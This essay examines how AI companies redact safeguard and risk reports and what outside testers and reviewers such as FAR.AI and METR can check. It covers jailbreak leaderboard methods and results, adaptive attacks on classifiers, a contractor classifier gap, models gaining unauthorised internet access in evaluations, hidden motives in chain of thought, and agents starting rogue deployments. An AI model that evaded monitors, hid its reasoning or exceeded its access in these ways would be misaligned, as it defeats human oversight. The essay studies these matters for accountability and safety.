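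The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. That would make companies rely more on monitoring, the part of their defences that secrecy protects best.

The institute kept some details of its method secret and did not release code or working attacks. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. Withholding the instructions for an attack can therefore slow even an expert considerably. There is no comparable evidence that withholding a description of the defence has the same effect.

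### What Anthropic published anyway

Anthropic has published a good deal about its classifiers. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described how they built the classifiers and included the written rules in an appendix, but left out certain details "to preserve system security".

Participants in the public challenge the next month could have read the paper first, but only four beat the system, and each took at least an estimated 33 hours. Knowing the general design evidently didn't make the system easy to break. The result can't show whether that knowledge helped a little, because nobody recorded who had read the paper, and nobody tested a similar group who hadn't.

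In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic later described a newer design and named two broad kinds of attack that still worked on the old one. Publishing weaknesses is safer once a replacement is ready. Swire similarly argued that attackers' map of a defender's pits becomes useless if the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones. A company that retrains its classifiers often could therefore publish some details after a delay, provided the new version doesn't have the same weaknesses.

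A more direct experiment would give the full safeguard report to one group of red-teamers and the public version to another, equally skilled group. Both would attack the same system under the same limits, and the developer would compare how long each took to find a universal jailbreak. No developer appears to have published such a comparison. The experiment would be fairly cheap for a company that already runs bug bounties, and the company could repeat it with individual sections of the report to find out which details help attackers.

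### The value of each detail

The table rates the usual contents of a safeguard report. "Evidence" means that at least one test or documented case supports the rating, and often there is only one. "Judgement" means that the rating is based on reasoning alone.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Use to a reader judging sufficiency | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat pathways, including the steps where a novice most needs help | High (judgement) | High (evidence) | They could guide someone building a weapon, but outsiders couldn't judge Anthropic's 2025 conclusion without them |
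| Blocked topics in general terms | Low (evidence) | Medium (evidence) | Anthropic published its rules before the public challenge; readers couldn't tell whether Grok 4's answers about sarin were failures |
| Exact forbidden requests | High (evidence) | Medium (judgement) | They helped government testers choose targets; a few harmless examples would satisfy most readers |
| Classifier cut-offs | Low alone (judgement); high with live scores (evidence) | Low (judgement) | Readers learn more from the error rates that a cut-off produces |
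| Pass marks that safeguards must meet | Low (judgement) | High (evidence) | Readers couldn't interpret OpenAI's 16 submissions above its undisclosed thresholds |
| Miss rates | Low overall, medium if broken down by topic (judgement) | High if the company describes the test (evidence) | A breakdown might show where to attack; rates for the same filters varied widely between tests |
| Number and skill of testers | Very low (judgement) | High (evidence) | Readers couldn't interpret Anthropic's 2025 bounty without them |
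| Hours to first break | Low (judgement) | High (evidence) | The figure might point attackers to the weakest product, but it is the most direct measure of resistance |
| Response times | Low (judgement) | High (evidence) | Attackers can retry a jailbreak to see if it still works; Anthropic's forecast depends on quick repairs |
| Rules for vetting and monitoring users | High (judgement) | Medium (judgement) | Attackers could prepare a convincing application or stay below a limit; readers mainly need to know how well the rules work |

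Most of the low ratings for usefulness to attackers rest on judgement, so people who say these details are harmless have little more direct evidence than people who say they are dangerous. But some of these judgements are much safer than others. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of testers. The number of hours testers took to first break the safeguards is slightly more useful, since an attacker choosing between two companies' models would prefer the one that testers broke in an afternoon. A high figure might also discourage attackers.

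Pass marks raise a different problem. Hall and colleagues point out that people start to game a measure once it is used to make important decisions, and say they know of no good parallel in computer security. The developer is most likely to game a safeguard report's pass mark and already knows the mark, so hiding it from readers would only make the gaming harder to notice.

Concern about helping attackers is a good reason to withhold exact forbidden requests and the rules for catching suspicious users, but a poor one to withhold pass marks, response times or basic facts about the testing. Readers can manage without most of the sensitive detail if they know how the safeguards performed. A company might still have commercial reasons to keep some of the less dangerous facts private, but it should state those reasons openly.

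Threat pathways are the hardest case because attackers and readers both have a lot to gain from learning about them. They belong in Swire's information-sharing case, where a company has to inform the people who need the information without informing everyone. Waiting a year before publishing wouldn't solve the problem, because a description of the steps where a novice most needs help stays useful to attackers for as long as the route to the weapon works. Classifier cut-offs are different, since a company can make the old ones useless by replacing the classifier.

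## What outsiders can learn by testing released models

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims without reading its safeguard report, because anyone can buy access to a released model and try to break its safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* criticizes developers for measuring safety privately, against standards they set themselves. Outside testers can measure at least part of it publicly and apply the same standard to every company. If people could learn enough from such tests, companies' redactions would matter much less.

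### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit that had earlier tested ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4, launched a public ranking of how well leading models resist jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

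The testers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and two experts rated each of these. The other half make their harmful purpose obvious. The testers then combined 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked the other 500.

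To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on all 72. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one or more fields. Automated graders accept an answer only if it is helpful and on topic and contains at least half of the harmful content the testers were looking for.

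| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. The comparison is still worrying because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, where more than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked in at least one field.

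The totals combine five fields, so they can mislead someone who mainly worries about bioweapons. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four fields. The improvement in biology appears in the breakdown by field but not in the overall ranking.

Outsiders couldn't have learned these results from the companies' documents. In 2025 xAI said it aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 got answers to at least 15 in 20 of FAR.AI's requests in at least one field. This doesn't strictly contradict xAI, because its limit depends on which requests and attacks it includes, but nobody could have guessed from the limit how easily an attacker could exceed it. Google published very little in 2025 about how well its safeguards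 worked, so an outside test of Gemini is especially useful.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art protections, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several layers of safeguards to achieve this.

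According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI based the standard entirely on defences that developers already use in their products. A company that fails therefore can't argue that nobody knows how to do better. The announcement suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts.

Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. The standard also covers only whether the model gives dangerous answers, so a company could presumably meet it with excellent filters and no system for catching abusive accounts.

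### Why a break tells more than a failed attempt

A single reproducible universal jailbreak disproves a company's claim that nobody can find one for its model, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers didn't succeed with those methods at that time. None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks drawn the same way would count as universal jailbreaks, but the bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

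Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the leaderboard is least informative about the two models that did best. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which beat earlier classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, was adaptive. Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, but he doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what is possible.

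FAR.AI's grading errors also make a low count of jailbreaks less reassuring. When staff checked 600 answers by hand, the automated graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology, they had missed 33%. If the graders missed the same share for every attack, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since ten biology jailbreaks did qualify on Grok 4.3, but a count of zero in biology is still weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, though they don't think this affects the comparison between models.

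Breaking a model's safeguards doesn't show that its harmful answers are correct, and FAR.AI didn't check whether they were. Checking can be dangerous. A tester would have to show weapons instructions to an expert who could spot the mistakes, and a corrected version would be more dangerous than the original. A laboratory test could mean making part of the weapon. FAR.AI's graders instead looked for content that another AI model had given in response to the same request, so they might reward a mistake that both models made.

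In 2025 Anthropic argued that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which would make a successful jailbreak less alarming. Timm and colleagues cite newer research finding that this effect disappears as models become more capable. A company can also respond, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, that anyone developing the jailbreak would have lost their account before finishing it. Outsiders would find this claim very hard to check.

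### What a customer account can't reach

Anthropic says it runs more powerful classifiers after the fact to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. A tester can't observe those classifiers directly, only whether a ban follows. Bans are also hard to test. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and a company that saw so many harmful requests from an unknown customer might well close the account for breaking its terms of use. If the company exempts the tester from bans, the tester can finish but won't learn how quickly a real attacker would be caught.

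Companies publish some evidence about this monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of abuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show that a company catches some abusers, but readers can't work out what share without knowing how many it misses.

Outsiders can measure how long a company takes to fix a jailbreak they reported by retrying it. But a company may also change its safeguards for other reasons, and old test results may not apply to the new version. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company retrained its biology classifier after the model's launch to block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful content, but outsiders would need to repeat their own tests to confirm this. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard when companies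 release major new models, so a filter change between releases could go untested for months.

Ordinary customers also can't test what other people can do with the same model. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 without some of Fable's safeguards. FAR.AI tested only Fable. In 2025 Anthropic let some users work without its bioweapon classifiers after vetting their organisations and security practices. An outsider would probably have to apply under a false identity to find out how strict such vetting is, and few reputable testers would do that.

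Some models never reach customers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company has no plans to release. Outside organisations test some models before release, but only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that when outside organisations test an unreleased model whose cyber safeguards have been weakened, it now asks each of them to agree to follow certain good practices.

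### The contractor platforms

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) provides the clearest example of what customers can't test. It disclosed in August that contractors had held about 133 million exchanges over eleven months without the bioweapon classifiers. The Next Web reported that the cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing from these conversations reached the people and systems that review suspicious traffic. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. It concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

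Anyone who tested Claude as a customer during those months would have found the classifiers running. Outside red-teaming measures only how hard it is to jailbreak the classifiers, so better tests of the public product would only have made people more confident in a system with a large hole in it. Mowshowitz concludes that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

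Reading Anthropic's documents would not have helped much either. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report, so even someone with the unredacted text would have had to think to ask about them. The contractors were in the best position to notice, but they may not have known that the classifiers were supposed to be running, and California's whistleblower protections don't cover them.

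Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have both harmless and harmful uses.

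Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point in the evidence. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, almost a tenth of the 378 could still have been harmful. An attacker who had taken a job as a red-teamer would also have had a perfect excuse for asking dangerous questions, so staff reading the transcripts might not have recognised the misuse. Outsiders also don't know how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

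Anthropic concludes that there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found a second problem on the same platforms after an outsider sent a tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological content. The company says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

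Anthropic also struggled to find failures in its own testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. Outsiders have very little chance of finding such failures without the developer's records, since a developer with all of them can take seven months to notice one.

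### How far testing can replace reading

For judging whether a released model resists known jailbreaks, a good outside test is better evidence than the company's own report. The testers choose the attacks and can use the same ones on every company's model. Readers who have these results don't need most of the block rates that the company reports.

Outside testers publish redacted reports too. FAR.AI removed details of successful jailbreaks from its public report. It showed the full version to frontier companies before publication and offers it to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The public has to trust FAR.AI about the missing details, but another team can run its own attacks on the same models to see whether it gets a similar ranking. Outsiders can't test a company's threat model or monitoring this way.

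Testing can't replace the parts of a safeguard report that explain which attackers the company has in mind, how it catches them and who gets access without filters. Outsiders still need to test the model, because the report may describe a filter that works worse than the company believes. Even a trusted reader can miss problems that nobody wrote down. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

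Finding the contractor gap meant comparing the places where people could use Anthropic's models with the places where the classifiers ran. That requires access to the company's systems, which neither a customer account nor the full report provides.

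## How outside reviews of unredacted reports have worked

A few outsiders have had much more access than any customer. Since October 2025, METR has read unredacted versions of several Anthropic risk reports and published its opinion of them, and sometimes of the redactions. Although these reviews mostly concern misaligned behaviour (models acting against their developers' intentions) and the use of AI to speed up AI research, they are the best public record of what a reader of the full text finds and how much of it everyone else learns.

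Outside reviews of unredacted reports contain little about misuse safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but METR said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had reviewed neither and lacked expertise in such weapons. The nearest equivalent for misuse is probably the work of the US and UK government testers who received Anthropic's safeguard reports in 2025. But they used the reports to look for jailbreaks, and the public account of their findings comes from Anthropic. SecureBio has the biological expertise that METR lacks, and Anthropic named it as one of its outside evaluators in October 2026, so it would be well placed to review a full safeguard report.

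### Four tests for a redaction

METR started with a pilot review. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team unredacted and redacted versions of a draft report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in the draft that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and left help with biological weapons out of scope. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions.

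METR judged the redactions by four tests set out in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It used the same tests on a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Test | Pilot report (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 report (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much? | Small cuts about training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research; Anthropic marked each one in place | Five passages, each with a footnote |
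| Justification: do the stated reasons hold up? | Yes; the cuts fit Anthropic's two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | Mostly; Anthropic labelled four cuts as intellectual property, but one of those was only commercially sensitive |
| Balance: is the trade-off between secrecy and openness reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
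| Materiality: does the missing text affect METR's view of the claims? | Yes, in the case of two cuts about how Opus 4 and 4.1 compared with earlier models | Not much |

The fifth redaction in the Opus 4.6 report was labelled as being for "public safety reasons". METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security, meaning the protection of the company's own defences. The complaint was small, but making it required reading the deleted passage.

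The pilot shows that a redaction can be justified even when it removes important evidence. Anthropic's argument depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic supported this claim with an estimate of *effective compute*, which measures how much computing power it would have taken to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. METR needed the estimate to assess the claim, but agreed that Anthropic should withhold it from the public because competitors could plausibly benefit.

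METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise what it had removed, and the published report told readers that METR had seen such an estimate. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing and who had read it. However, METR couldn't verify the estimate directly and had to trust Anthropic, so readers who trusted METR on this point were also relying on Anthropic.

An outsider can't apply these tests to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguard report. Most of its cuts are unmarked, so applying even the first test, scope, requires the full version.

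### What METR learned by asking questions

Some of METR's most useful discoveries were unrelated to redacted passages. During the pilot, METR sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One group of questions concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to hide its motives, making its written reasoning a less reliable way to detect them.

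Anthropic first indicated that Opus 4 had been subject to a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake seems to have been honest, and a reviewer who only read the full report would probably have missed it.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against the accounts of employees who hadn't seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One volunteer's account is very weak protection against a misleading answer, though, and the answers remain private.

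METR asked more than two dozen questions in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic told it that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check suggested that those tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model probably did worse on it than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

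These facts were missing even from the unredacted report, and METR says it didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included them. The four tests apply only to text that a company writes and then removes, so they don't cover anything the company leaves out from the start. California's SB 53 has much the same gap.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind this conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

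METR's questions and objections changed both reports. Its first draft on the pilot listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and its final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report led METR to drop 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. The public benefited from these changes even though it saw little of the evidence behind them.

### A conclusion without enough support

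METR published a much harsher judgement in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. But three had originally answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they had meant.

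Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can shift the result in only one direction. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question afterwards. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people thought the threshold unlikely and one didn't say.

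The survey's wording was a bigger problem. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero, so even sixteen answers of "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

Outsiders could have found some of these problems, because Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers and its explanation for them in the model's system card. But METR needed private access to read the questions and to learn about the missing answer. The section relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, but counting redactions wouldn't have revealed this, because the section contained none that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on.

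METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A reviewer of bioweapon safeguards would have much less evidence beyond the report to rely on, because a few months without an attack are weak evidence when attacks are rare anyway.

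### Four companies and a silent exit

Later in May, METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

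The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but they could still influence it in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether any other company withdrew. If one had left because it disliked the findings, the published results would give too favorable a picture.

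Companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR had told readers more: how many cuts there were, or at least what they concerned, and whether it agreed with the reasons for them. METR admits that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mention every removal.

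METR was unusually frank about where it held back. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. That may be ordinary care, but METR doesn't say that it was equally strict with flattering claims. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers could learn little from the report about which one had the weakest protections.

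Some METR staff have tested AI companies' systems directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results. Both exercises tested the monitoring of AI agents rather than customers, but a company could let outsiders attack its misuse monitoring in the same way. That would provide evidence about a part of the safeguards that neither ordinary customers nor readers of a report can test.

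### Two lighter reviews

METR's later work was not always as thorough. In September 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

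In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. They worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced that it would give evaluators much deeper access, and they expected future terms to differ.

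A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. It does less harm if readers can tell when a company has used it. Anthropic had the same veto over METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the February risk report, but it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. If Anthropic had blocked either review, people could have asked what happened to it, whereas they wouldn't have known to ask about a company that left the four-company project.

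### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August risk report provides the clearest measured difference between a public and a private version. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of 2, but privately thought the figure might plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

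The public statement was literally consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference matters because of Anthropic's policy threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from things like extra computing power. Someone who read only the public version would probably have thought that Anthropic was below the threshold, when the private version suggested that it might already have crossed it.

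In its November review of this section, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

The same thing could happen with misuse safeguards. Suppose a company requires that no tester find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, and the fastest tester takes an estimated 41 (invented figures). The company could truthfully announce that its safeguards had passed, and disclose only in its full report that the estimate was rough and the real time might have been 30 hours. A reader who learned only the result would be much more confident than the people who wrote the report.

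### Most of the best evidence removed

On 5 November, the same day as that review, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and researchers who could explain them. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

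Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the headline figure the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

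The main published evidence on the pace of progress is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved on it about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An outsider with only this evidence could reasonably believe that the pace had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

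METR's own range was also wide, so the hidden evidence may have helped it more with explaining the acceleration than with measuring it. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but stressed that this was subjective. The public can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between the possible explanations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Forecasters would badly want to read that analysis because it covers the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further.

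METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, to show readers what was missing. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without giving away what they concealed. Any redaction log has this problem. For example, a company that removed the steps where a novice most needs help building a weapon could describe them only vaguely.

Brinsa reports that METR admitted readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same commercial reasons Anthropic later gave to a UK parliamentary committee. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise.

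The verdict was useful even without most of its evidence. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She compared the public text with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's assessment influenced that decision, but they could still debate it.

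### When Anthropic has to bring in a reviewer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the company has significantly redacted the public version. The rule discourages heavy redaction, since the company must then show an outsider what it withholds from the public. It also focuses reviewers' limited time on the most capable models and the reports that the public is least able to judge.

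The rule depends heavily on what counts as "significant". One short deletion can matter more than ten pages, so a sensible standard would be whether the conclusion depends on the missing text, as in METR's fourth test. Redactions trigger the rule, so it could also miss a report that has none. For example, much of the evidence in the February section that METR criticised was private, but Anthropic had not listed any redactions for METR to assess.

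The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap by requesting an outside review itself. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August 2026 risk report, the Trust had not requested one for it.

Anthropic has also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment section of its risk report for August, and Claude objected that an incident was missing. A model can read a long report quickly, and a company can show it secrets without worrying that it will take them to a competitor.

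But Claude was reviewing an argument that Anthropic's models, including Claude models, were unlikely to be dangerously misaligned. If the argument were wrong, Claude itself might be misaligned and its review untrustworthy. This problem would be less serious in a review of misuse safeguards, where the danger comes from customers. Claude could still share its developers' blind spots, and Anthropic decides which documents it sees and whether to publish its review.

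### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company host outside evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

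Much of the evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this, but thinks it would probably have to recuse itself if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, for example, would normally have a conflict of interest.

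METR's finances are less of a concern. METR says that donations fund its work, and it evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should also help with the shortage of staff. Unlike a typical auditor, it therefore doesn't depend on the client for its next fee. But AI companies do give it free access to their models, and it couldn't review an unredacted report without their permission. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's need for access makes operational independence difficult.

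The terms of METR's reviews show how much control the companies had.

| Review | Company's control over METR's text | How the company used it, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
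| February risk report, May 2026 | Redaction and veto | Made no redactions |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Redaction of private information; silent exit; no approval of the final text | Removed details that METR mostly didn't list |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| August risk report on misalignment, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | Made no redactions |
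| Research speed, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic made almost no changes to METR's text when METR was commenting on a report the company had written, but redacted heavily when METR had gathered extensive internal data itself. One explanation is that the November data were much more valuable to competitors. That would suggest that deeper access can make the verdict more reliable without giving the public more evidence.

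METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are the best evidence in METR's favour. It announced that a section of Anthropic's risk report failed to support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published either finding. METR published the second in November, after Gyges had written and two weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering.

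But METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. An honest reviewer would have done the same if the risk was low, so these verdicts can't settle the question. A better test would be a case in which METR thought a model was too dangerous to release, but none of these four reviews provided one. Customers were already using Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 when METR reviewed them, and the November review covered the models Anthropic had in July.

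Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer because METR can't give itself the right to enter Anthropic's offices or publish what it finds there. It can improve its staffing with more money, and it can keep employees away from reviews that involve their friends. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, but METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal power to stay if the company asks it to leave.

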